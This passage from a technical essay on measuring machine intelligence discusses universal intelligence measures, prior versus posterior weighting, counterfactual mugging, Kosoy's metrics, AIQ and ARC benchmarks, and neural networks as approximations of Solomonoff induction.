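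### Scores without a fixed reward

Υ_D gives a low score to an agent that is very effective at something other than earning reward, however much data the evaluator uses. Jessica Taylor, in *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, compares this to calling a machine stupid for making so few staples when it makes huge numbers of paperclips. Taylor instead proposes, roughly, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal. For example, paperclip makers and staple makers both need energy.

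Taylor would then look for an agent's goals in whatever can change without changing its intelligence. In a small example, an agent at a starting point can go left or right and then has to stay there. It assigns a value to each of the three places and goes left or right, depending on which has the higher value. The values of "left" and "right" can be anything, but the value of "start" has to equal the larger of the two. So the agent's goals are in the values of "left" and "right". Changing only the value of "start" breaks the rule, and in a larger system that kind of change could lead to wasteful behaviour.

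The proposal depends on knowledge of our world, though Taylor doesn't spell out how. Energy is useful here because of our physics, but a random environment with two buttons may have nothing like it. To decide what counts as an instrumental goal, an evaluator needs something like the posterior over environments. A commenter objected that convergent goals exist only when an agent acts more than once. Answering a single maths question takes intelligence, but the agent has no later turn in which resources could help. Taylor replied that cases with many turns matter more and that a generalization might cover single-turn cases.

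*Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (McCane, 2026) derives the reward from the environment, so nobody has to specify it from outside. The evaluator still has to choose a resource, such as program length, time or energy, and that choice determines whether the measure is computable. If the resource is the number of actions, a computer can calculate the measure in polynomial time. McCane separately reports an agent's competence relative to the best possible and how quickly that competence improves with experience. For the learner in the five-hypothesis example, this would separate its excellent long-run guesses from its mistake on the second bit, whereas a single blank-start score combines them.

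### A language model as the reference machine

Another way to bring knowledge of our world into a test is to measure complexity with a language model, as Hernández-Orallo (2026) does in *Artificiality's First Exam*. Each item in the test is a sequence to continue. Its difficulty is the smallest number of bits needed to encode a prompt that makes the reference model produce the right answer, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens that the model uses. A prompt takes fewer bits if the model assigns its words a higher probability after seeing the sequence. For example, "the kings and queens of England" is a short program that makes a language model continue the sequence William I, William II, Henry I, while a bare Turing machine would treat those names like arbitrary text.

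An item would be unfair if the surviving programs predicted different next terms. The letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with c, if the nth letter appears n times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice. Both rules are about equally simple, so the test would reject this item. An acceptable item must show enough terms that every rule nearly as short as the shortest one gives the same continuation. The margin is the length of the shortest exception clause, so rules like D* don't count as rivals.

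Hernández-Orallo gave the first set of items to twelve language models, using a reference model with 14 billion parameters. Performance fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' measured abilities correlated at 0.76 with an existing index of AI capability. The test could still certify items across a range of about 190 bits beyond the strongest model's ability.

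This is good evidence that complexity relative to human knowledge tracks how hard items are for language models. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because the reference machine and the tested systems learned from similar text. The items also involve no actions, so the test can't measure how a system would behave in a world that responds to it.

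## Should the test do the updating, or the agent?

When Altair proposed using the posterior in *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a commenter replied that the agent should do the updating. The learner in the five-hypothesis example seems to support this. It eventually predicts every deterministic hypothesis correctly, and it has the highest long-run score of the policies compared under both the prior (0.934) and the posterior (0.999). An evaluator who only wants to know which of these policies is best doesn't need to update the prior.

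Updating shrinks the learner's lead over the best fixed policy from 0.17 under the prior to 0.015 under the posterior. Once the evaluator has ruled out most of the worlds, a fixed policy with the right pattern built in does almost as well as one that can discover the pattern.

The commenter's reply works best when the agent has a long time to learn and can recover from its mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* uses regret to measure how much expected reward an agent loses while learning, compared with following the best-informed policy. If an agent chooses among K slot machines for T rounds, its worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(KT), however it learns. For two machines with rewards of up to 1 per round, that is about 14 over 100 rounds and 141 over 10,000, ignoring a constant factor. The loss per round therefore falls from 14% to 1.4%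 of the maximum reward. Under mild assumptions about discounting, the average loss per round of an agent that uses Thompson sampling approaches zero in any computable environment where mistakes don't permanently reduce the reward it can get.

### Short lives and fatal mistakes

Many agents don't have 10,000 rounds. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when an agent with a limited lifetime should learn at all. Their agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. One always pays 0. The other's average payoff is drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 at the start of each life and then stays fixed. Individual payoffs vary around that average, so one pull gives only a rough estimate of it. The agent can try the uncertain arm a few times and then stick with whichever arm looks better, or it can always choose the arm that pays 0.

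Suppose both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1. A trial yields 1 less than the safe arm on average, and the information from a single trial is worth about 0.025 for each remaining pull, so one trial is worthwhile only in a life of at least 41 pulls. An agent with 40 pulls should always take the safe arm, even though the uncertain arm is better in 16% of lives. An agent with 100 pulls does best to make two trials, which raise its total payoff by about 2.3 on average. If single payoffs vary five times as much, even 100 pulls are too few to make learning worthwhile.

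Lange and Sprekeler then trained neural networks on this task and found the same two kinds of behaviour. For settings where learning was only slightly better, they trained 1,000 networks from different starting points. Some explored, while others never tried the uncertain arm. They concluded that it makes sense to build in behaviour that works in every life, and also behaviour that would be well worth learning but takes too long to learn.

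Evolution does the updating for an animal, and training does it for a network, before the agent's life begins. The resulting built-in behaviour adds little to the agent's score on a test with prior weights, because most built-in behaviour that suits our world is useless in the worlds that short programs produce.

A longer life doesn't help with fatal mistakes, and the theorem Cohen and colleagues proved about self-destruction also covers other events. If an agent is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, then for any event it could cause, such as flooding a city, it eventually either causes the event or becomes unable to. They add that, for every agent of this kind that existed when they wrote, this holds even in worlds where the agent's reward is near-maximal. To avoid flooding the city while remaining able to flood it, an agent has to give up the guarantee and rely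 on knowledge it didn't get by trying things.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that even an agent that knows its world perfectly can have regret that grows in proportion to time. Suppose an agent values each reward at 40% of the same reward one round earlier. It can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 in every later round. The second option is worth only 0.4 + 0.16 + … ≈ 0.67 to it, so it takes the first. After 1,000 rounds it has earned 1 instead of 999. This regret comes from the agent's impatience, which updating wouldn't fix.

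An evaluator's extra knowledge can also reverse the judgement of who chose well. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player who answers Yes to the thirteenth $10 note is shot. An evaluator who knows about the gun and weights the worlds accordingly gives the higher score to the player who failed to notice the pattern, even though the other player made better use of the information available to both.

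One compromise is to let the agent practise on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expected that very powerful agents such as AIXI would then score highly on any universal machine. AIXI with a dogmatic prior is a counterexample, because it never tries the actions that would correct its beliefs. But practice helps ordinary learners, and if the practice environments come from our world, the agent gets some of the evaluator's knowledge by doing the updating itself.

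### The child and the adult

Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. A child adapts quickly to new situations but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished *fluid* intelligence, a general ability to deal with new problems, from *crystallized* intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but usually has less crystallized intelligence.

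Legg and Hutter take intelligence to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Solving a hard problem doesn't necessarily show this ability, because a person might solve it immediately from experience or eventually by patiently trying a vast number of possible answers. They therefore prefer "dynamic" tests, which give the person feedback after each problem to use on the next, to standard IQ tests, which can underrate a fast learner who has had little schooling.

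Prior weights are suited to measuring fluid intelligence, because hardly any fact about our world helps across all computable environments. Suppose a navigator knows the tides and coastlines of every sea on Earth. If our physics takes about 16,000 bits to describe, as Hutter guessed, the environments that contain those seas have a combined weight of roughly 2^−16,000. Perfect navigation can't add more than that to the navigator's universal intelligence, Υ. Knowing the tides gets ships into port, but it would raise Υ far less than finding the right one of two buttons a round sooner.

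Under posterior weights, an agent gets credit for this knowledge, but so does a printed tide table. Legg and Hutter considered a similar case, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that answers every question from an enormous look-up table. They replied that they don't care how an agent works, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Their reply is easy to accept when the table has to cover all kinds of worlds, since it would be impossibly large. The update makes the reply harder to accept, because the table then has to cover only worlds like ours and could fit in a book if the goal were narrow enough.

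*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats skill as a product of intelligence, not as intelligence itself, because enough built-in knowledge or practice can produce high skill at any task with little ability to generalize. It proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into skill across a stated range of tasks, allowing for how much generalization the tasks require. If two navigators begin with the same knowledge and make the same voyages, the one who ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this measure.

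That comparison is useful to someone choosing an apprentice. But it removes information needed to predict where a ship will end up, because the ship arrives whether its navigator learned the tides in a week or in thirty years. Intelligence tests for people have long used both kinds of measure. Wechsler's tests include vocabulary and general knowledge, while Raven's matrices use sequences of abstract shapes and are popular where differences in language or culture could distort the result.

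Legg and Hutter also wanted a measure that favours no species or culture and doesn't need revision as technology and knowledge change. Υ_D, the score with posterior weights, fails the second requirement by design. In the five-hypothesis example, eight bits of data lowered the score of "always 0" from 0.760 to 0.485, although the policy stayed the same. But Legg and Hutter also say a good test should have predictive power, as IQ tests do for school performance. A test that gives weight to refuted worlds is worse at predicting how well an agent will do on Earth.

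Legg and Veness came close to Altair's proposal. They thought that if an evaluator chooses a complex reference machine, it should closely resemble the real world, so that each challenge appears in the test about as often as it does in reality. They used a very simple machine for their own first tests because complex ones are much harder to build.

### A deal that punishes updating

In some decision problems, an agent does worse on average if it updates at all. In the 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov imagines Omega, a being that is always honest and can predict people's decisions. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 after tails. You hear about the deal only after the coin has landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again.

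| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average before the toss | Value once you know it is tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying is better by $4,950 on average before the toss, but worse by $100 once the coin has landed tails. A score with prior weights therefore ranks an agent that pays above one that refuses, and an informed score whose record includes the tails reverses that ranking. An agent that does its own updating will refuse to pay. Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent instead chooses the policy that looks best under its prior and keeps to it whatever it observes.

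Normally this advice makes no difference. A policy's average value is half its value after heads plus half its value after tails. If nothing you do after tails affects what happens after heads, you can maximize each half separately, and updating gives you the same policy. Omega's game doesn't meet this condition, because the payment after heads depends on what you would do after tails.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment receives only the actions an agent actually takes, so it can't contain an Omega that responds to the agent's whole policy. The conflict arises only in measures such as Orseau and Ring's, where the environment can read the agent's program.

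A reader of Nesov's post offered a more everyday case. While you are out, a lottery company comes to your door with the last two $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, one of which is the winner. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you pay Bob back? Another reader thought so, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But you also have an ordinary reason to pay, because you will see Bob again and may want him to do such favours in future. Nesov excluded such reasons by making the deal with Omega unique.

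Other predictors could reward the opposite policy. One commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 · (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 · p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If the prior treats the two as equally likely, an updateless agent should refuse. The case for paying therefore depends on knowing something about which predictors exist, and an agent would normally learn that from data.

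A follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, raises the question of where the probability of ½ comes from. It is the probability you would have assigned after hearing that the coin was fair but before hearing how it landed. An updateless agent could go back further, to the Solomonoff prior. In the five-hypothesis example, suppose Omega asks for 1 unit in our world and says that it would have given 10 if the data had been all zeros. The all-zeros hypothesis had 64/121 of the prior weight, so agreeing is worth 10 · 64/121 − 57/121 ≈ 4.8 under the prior. But the second bit of the record refuted that hypothesis, so agreeing now means giving up a real unit for the sake of a world that doesn't match our data.

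### Kosoy's metrics

Vanessa Kosoy developed a series of intelligence measures that move towards the updateless view. They treat writing an agent's program as a decision and score the program by how good that decision was. The first, in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, uses the Solomonoff prior updated on an imaginary period of observations that fit a model of physics.

In that post Kosoy also objected that a measure of intelligence should be verifiable with limited computation. Natural selection produced human intelligence using limited resources, so it must be possible to detect intelligence with similarly limited resources. Legg and Hutter's measure runs random programs with no limit on running time. The longest running time among halting programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length, while a program's weight only halves with each added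 bit, so the average running time is infinite. Kosoy suggested replacing the Solomonoff prior with the closest distribution that allows efficient prediction, but wasn't convinced this was right and listed the problem as unsolved.

Updating on our data doesn't solve this problem either, because programs that match the data can also be extremely slow. Natural selection avoided the problem because it tested each animal only on Earth, without averaging over other worlds or having to simulate this one. The evolutionary argument therefore shows at most that success in our world is easy to detect, so it supports a measure tied to our world better than one that covers all programs.

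A later version, in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, dates from February 2014 and is, in Kosoy's words, "partially updated". A hypothesis H about the universe gets the weight

2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t))

where L(H) is its length in bits, t(H) is how long it agrees with a built-in model of the agent and its surroundings, and t sets how much to trust that model. With t = 1,000 steps, a hypothesis that always fits the model keeps its full weight. One that breaks the model after 1,000 steps keeps 63%, and one that breaks it after a single step keeps 0.1%, as if it were 10 bits longer. An ordinary update on 1,000 steps of data would have reduced that last weight to zero.

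Kosoy scores a program by asking what utility would follow logically if the process that creates the agent produced that program. Omega's prediction follows from the same assumption, so a program that pays gets credit for the $10,000. This doesn't work if the agent would never have existed after heads, because the simple versions define utility using a model that assumes the agent exists.

The March 2014 follow-up removes the update on the physical universe. Kosoy had found t hard to set, and had noticed that an agent that discovered even a small early violation of its built-in model would have no reason left to trust its own mind. In the new version, the model describes only an idealized copy of the agent's hardware that nothing can damage, and the physical universe gets the plain Solomonoff prior. This restores every world that Altair wanted to remove. It is suited to choosing the best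 program to write before knowing anything about the universe, but an evaluator on Earth is rarely in that position. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a later paper by Kosoy and Appel, develops a new decision theory that works out which computations a universe runs and uses this to locate the agent inside it.

### Caring only about the actual world

Some people reply that they don't care what would have happened in worlds that aren't real. An agent with those values can refuse to pay Omega without contradicting itself. The reply is even stronger for an evaluator who wants to predict an agent's effects in this world, because after tails the payer loses $100 and nobody here gains $10,000.

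Someone who cares only about the actual world can still have a reason to pay. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. In the actual world, a person who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and a person who always refuses gets nothing.

A posterior-weighted score can handle this case if its environments include predictors that respond to the agent's policy. It then gives the payer $9,900, and an average of $4,950 for each of Nesov's deals whose coin is still to be tossed, because the record contains no information about how those coins will land. The posterior and the updateless measures differ only on deals whose outcome the evaluator already knows. Even in those deals, the posterior gives the right answer for forecasting what the agent will do to this world.

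The remaining dispute is about which worlds are real. Someone who believes that every mathematically possible universe exists may regard refuted worlds as distant places and want agents to make sacrifices for them. Even then, agents that give up resources here for other universes will tend to lose influence in this one to agents that don't. An evaluator who wants to know which agents will have the most influence in this universe should therefore expect many of them to care only about what happens in it.

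## Can the posterior be approximated in practice?

Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior or its posterior, so an evaluator who chooses either one needs an approximation. The most literal method is to generate random programs, run each one for a limited time and keep those that reproduce the record. But almost none would reproduce it, because only about one random program in 64 million would reproduce 26 unpredictable bits, and a single photograph has millions of them.

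Researchers therefore use less direct methods. They approximate the prior by limiting how long programs may run, and the posterior by picking test tasks from our world by hand or training neural networks on data from it.

### Counting running time

In the 1970s Leonid Levin proposed a version of Kolmogorov complexity that a computer can calculate, because it counts running time as well as length:

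Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

Here t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time adds 1 to the total, as does making the program one bit longer.

We can find Kt(x) by running all programs in rounds. In round k, each program of length l gets 2^(k−l) steps, so short programs get more time than long ones. The first round in which any program prints x gives Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number. The search doesn't require knowing whether an unfinished program would eventually stop. Because the weights 2^−l of all programs add up to at most 1, round k takes at most 2^k steps.

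That is still far too many steps. If the best program for a string of a million zeros is 100 bits long and runs for about a million steps, Kt is 120 and the search can take 2^121 steps. At 10^18 steps per second, that would take 84 billion years.

A *speed prior* carries the same idea over to probabilities. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first one in 2002. Filan, Leike and Hutter, in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), study a variant that divides each program's weight by its running time:

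S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x), over all programs p whose output begins with x

This prior provably predicts almost as well as Solomonoff's if the process behind the data can be computed in polynomial time. The bound on its loss is worse by only a logarithmic factor. But the method given for calculating the prior takes doubly exponential time. For a record of ten bits, 2^(2^10) is a number with 309 digits. It has also been proved that no polynomial-time method exists.

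A speed prior also fits our world worse than the Solomonoff prior does. It divides the weight of a universe that takes 10^140 steps to simulate by 10^140, but divides the weight of a board game that finishes in a million steps by only a million.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness found a way to test agents without calculating any complexities. They generate programs from random bits, so short programs turn up more often and the weighting takes care of itself. An agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is then its plain average reward over N sampled programs:

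AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

where V̂(π, pᵢ) is the reward that agent π collects in one trial with program pᵢ. By comparison, an earlier test that needed the complexity of each item had to run over 2 trillion programs to find it for a program of 15 symbols.

The test's reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping. The test adds a ninth symbol that writes a random number. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs a reward from −100 to 100, followed by an observation. About 10% of programs exceed the limit of 1,000 steps per round, and the test discards them. The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed. The test runs every program both ways, so an agent that acts at random scores 0.

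Legg and Veness used 10,000 programs per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents came out in this order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Q-learning, with a table of how good each action is after each observation |
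| Q(λ) | The same, but also gives credit to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | The same, but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI with a mixture of simple models and simulated futures |

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials every learner scored lower, but only MC-AIXI changed rank, because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more simulated futures to plan with consistently raised its score, while giving its model a longer history helped only up to about eight symbols.

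Almost 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had more than 20. Legg and Veness looked through some of the programs and could not understand many of the 30-symbol environments. If a symbol takes about three bits, these environments are about 90 bits long, close to the 100-bit level above which Alexander expected environments to stop mattering.

Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine, with small variations that didn't affect the ranking of agents. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated their experiments and got similar results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents, but different values for MC-AIXI. Changing the number of available actions also made some difference, contrary to the original report. Vadinský judged their test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and thought its environments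 might not yet be complex enough.

*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) tested two neural-network agents, VPG and PPO. Given enough training, both reached about the same maximum score as Q-learning. With little training the differences were large, and PPO learned faster than VPG. PPO has trained robots and game-playing systems that tabular Q-learning could never handle, so the similar maximum scores suggest that short BF programs don't reveal this advantage. An evaluator using posterior weights would expect it to matter a good deal.

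### Adapting the difficulty

Testing an agent on a random sample of programs wastes time on those that are much too easy or too hard for it. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes a test that begins with very simple environments and very short time limits. The next environment is more complex if the agent does well and simpler if it does badly. The examiner can stop at any time and read off a score, which gets more accurate the longer the test runs. The examiner can therefore use the same test for a slow animal and a fast program without knowing in advance how capable either is.

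Complexity here is measured by a variant of Kt, so that no environment takes too long to respond. The approach also requires more complex environments to be harder. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) found that Q-learning did worse as environments became more complex, and the experiment with people on small boards found a weaker effect in the same direction.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also required that the agent always be able to affect its rewards. This keeps one early mistake from ruining a trial, but it removes traps, which are common in our world, so the test can't distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one.

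### Choosing tasks from our world

Most tests of AI systems use tasks chosen by a designer who knows a lot about the world, rather than random programs. Such a set of tasks is an informal posterior that gives zero weight to every environment the designer thinks is irrelevant.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, is an unusually explicit case. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to recolour the largest shape or to continue a line until it hits a wall.

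Chollet built the tasks on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as counting and comparing small numbers, and basic geometry. Chollet wanted to make the assumed knowledge explicit and the same for everybody, so that differences in score would reflect learning. The rule "recolour the largest shape" is short for someone who already has the concept of a shape, but it is a long program in BF, so a random generator like the AIQ's would almost never produce it.

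The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions. When this version launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored below 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

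The low starting point is partly a result of how people design such tests. They look for tasks that humans can do and current models can't, so scores on a new test start near 0% even if the models fall only slightly short of what it takes. A steep rise then shows that the models have gained the particular skills they lacked when the designers chose the tasks, but not that their ability across all environments rose by anything like a factor of 70. Scores on the previous version also rose steeply, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2*, to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

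When tasks are chosen by hand, developers can also build thousands of games in the style of the published ones and train on them. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a system improved because of this training or because it got better at learning unfamiliar games in general. Results on new games that require the same core knowledge but look nothing like the published ones would be better evidence of general improvement.

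The difference between 70.3% and 100% came from the setup around the model, and it is large enough to affect rankings. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of Astra. So an evaluator has to decide whether the setup is part of the agent, much as they have to choose a universal machine to use Legg and Hutter's measure. A score of 100% also puts only a lower limit on what the agent can do, because the test has no harder tasks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's method would go on to more difficult games.

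### Networks as mixtures

A neural network can approximate the mixture ξ without listing any programs. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Suppose we generate each training sequence by drawing a process ν with probability w(ν) and sampling from it, and we train the network to reduce its log loss. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss is then exactly ξ, the mixture with weights w(ν).

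A network can be trained to predict sequences of coin flips, half of them from fair coins and half from coins that land heads 90% of the time. After three heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives the biased coin a probability of 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or about 85%, and the next flip an 84% chance of heads. If the network has reached the lowest possible loss, it also predicts 84%, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it and its parameters stay fixed while it processes the flips. The training data act as its prior, and the flips it has processed so far act as its record.

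One can approximate the Solomonoff prior by training a neural network on the outputs of random programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning Universal Predictors*, with programs written in a variant of the language BF. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps, use up to 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. The researchers trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences (500,000 batches of 128).

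Larger networks predicted better. To judge the predictions, Grau-Moya and colleagues took the program behind each test sequence, removed its useless instructions and counted the remaining bits. The ideal predictor's log loss on the sequence can't exceed that number. On average, every network's loss was also below this bound, even though the networks never saw the programs. The bound is loose because many programs can print the same sequence, and each adds to its probability.

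They also tested the networks on other kinds of data. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks such as reversing a string. LSTMs, another type of network, benefited most on sequences where each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. So training on random programs helped with other data, but only a little. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that such programs don't necessarily favour the tasks people care about, whereas language models learn from books, code and conversations that people wrote.

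One suggestion is to change how the programs are generated. A generator that avoided some pointless code produced "interesting" programs 137 times as often. Almost any such change provably leaves the prior universal, as long as every program can still be generated. An evaluator could therefore adjust the generator step by step to favour programs that fit our world, without ruling any program out.

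### From random computation to real text

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tested predictors of this kind on real data. Bloem used LSTMs with random weights in place of random programs. Each LSTM turned random characters into new ones. Another random LSTM could then process the output, and each pass added more structure. Bloem trained a transformer on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long.

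The transformer then predicted text from Wikipedia, a German book and JavaScript code without training on them. A predictor that guesses uniformly needs 8 bits per character. The transformer needed far fewer on all three, and also beat a simple statistical model that counted character patterns in the same stretch of text. Larger transformers did better still.

On most of the artificial tests, however, the simple model did as well as the transformer or better. One test repeatedly presents six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse order. A perfect predictor would need 0.5 bits per character, but the transformer never learned the pattern. A true Solomonoff predictor would find it quickly, so this network was far from universal, as Bloem acknowledges.

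Bloem then continued training on Wikipedia or on the Linux source code. The network reached roughly the same final performance as one trained from scratch, but about a million examples sooner. We would expect this from a better prior, because enough data makes up for a worse one. The initial training took 20 million artificial examples, so it saves training overall only if many later projects can reuse the resulting network.

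Several groups have since extended this work. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trains a network first on grids whose cells change by random rules, and then on ordinary text. The grids worked better as a first stage than web text did. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) finds that data from simple algorithms can teach skills that ordinary data don't, and that this helps with language, code and informal mathematics. According to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the advantage persists in larger models but doesn't come from learning something like grammar.

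In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a second network writes the programs and is rewarded for those at the edge of what the learner can predict. The learner sees no natural data, yet its predictions of natural data improve steadily as the amount of computing grows. This is good evidence that our world shares structure with the outputs of programs in general. Facts about our world, such as who wrote a book or how fast a ball falls, still have to come from observation.

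### Training on data from our world

Language models are trained directly on data from our world. We can measure how much they have learned by using them to compress files, because a symbol that the model predicted with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text. Chinchilla compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format.

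Those figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and anyone decompressing the files would need the model too. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that large models compress worse than standard software when the size of their parameters is included. They trained much smaller models on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound. These could handle several kinds of data at once, but unlike large models, they were generally poor at compressing kinds they had not been trained on.

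Whether to count the parameters depends on the purpose. If the aim is to find the shortest description of a file starting from nothing, they belong in the total, since they contain knowledge that someone had to collect. An evaluator using posterior weights already has the record and wants to know how well it helps to predict new data, so the figures without the parameters are the right ones.

The Hutter Prize task, compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, is closer to updating a prior on a single record. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the leading entry combines the predictions of many models, including neural networks. One of the top programs in a similar contest trains its network on the file while compressing it. Like a Solomonoff predictor, the program predicts each symbol from the ones before it, then learns from the symbol that came next.

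### How far training resembles updating

Training a neural network on data from our world resembles updating a simplicity prior. Both shift probability towards explanations that fit the data, and both can start with a preference for simple ones, since untrained networks tend to have it too. In Young's idealized version, learning from a collection of documents amounts to switching to a universal machine that suits them better. Genewein and colleagues suggest that current models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far. But Sterkenburg's objection applies here, because any computable predictor approximates the Solomonoff prior of *some* machine. The comparison is informative only if we can use it to learn something about how the network learns or what it will predict.

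The first difference is that Bayes' rule gives the same posterior regardless of the order of the data. A network trained on Wikipedia and then on Linux code ends up different from one trained in the reverse order, and it can forget much of what it learned first. Training makes small changes to the network's current parameters, each of which reduces the loss a little. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction* argues that this is a completely different learning algorithm from starting with a prior over all networks and conditioning it on the data.

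A trained network can also rule out possibilities that the Solomonoff posterior keeps. Genewein and colleagues point out that if a task had no weight in the training data, no prompt can make an ideally trained network treat that task as the likely one. Strange enough new observations would eventually change which hypothesis the Solomonoff predictor favors, but they might never change the network's predictions in the same way.

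Even within familiar tasks, language models don't always update consistently. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make after seeing more data. Otherwise they could predict the direction in which they will change their mind. Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this rule in leading models. Genewein and colleagues, who cite that study, reasonably see the violations as a gap between real networks and ideally trained ones. But the gap means we can't assume that a real model's forecasts are those of a posterior.

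The network learned from what people wrote, including their mistakes and fiction. It predicts the contents of the next document, which are often a good guide to the world but are sometimes wrong about it.

### Small average errors, large local ones

A network that falls slightly short of the ideal mixture can still fail badly in particular environments. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows how badly. Let η be the network's extra log loss compared with ξ, averaged over the training distribution and added up over the whole sequence. Averaged over environments in the same way, its total squared error exceeds that of ξ by at most η · ln 2. In a single environment μ with weight w, the bound is

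total squared error ≤ ln 2 · (√(log₂(1/w)) + √(η/w))²

For η = 0.01 and an environment with a weight of 2^−20 (about one in a million), the ideal mixture's total error is at most 14, counting the errors for both symbols. The bound for the network is about 7,900.

The damage can be of that order. Suppose that sequences from the rare environment always start with the same opening, which has a probability of 2^−20 under the mixture. A network could treat the 10,485 symbols after that opening as coin flips. This adds at most one bit of loss per symbol, in about one sequence out of a million, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 0.01 bits, which would be hard to notice from the average loss alone. But if the rare environment is deterministic, each of those forecasts has a squared error of ½, for a total of more than 5,000.

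This matters for a network trained on random programs, because an environment like ours has a tiny weight among them. Adding data from our world to the training remedies this. If a fraction λ of the sequences comes from the tasks of interest, λ replaces w. With λ = 10% and the same η, the network's average error on those tasks is at most 3.2 higher than that of the ideal mixture for those tasks. The other 90% can still come from random programs, so nothing computable has to be excluded. This is a mild form of Altair's proposal, since it raises the weight of our world without setting the other weights to zero.

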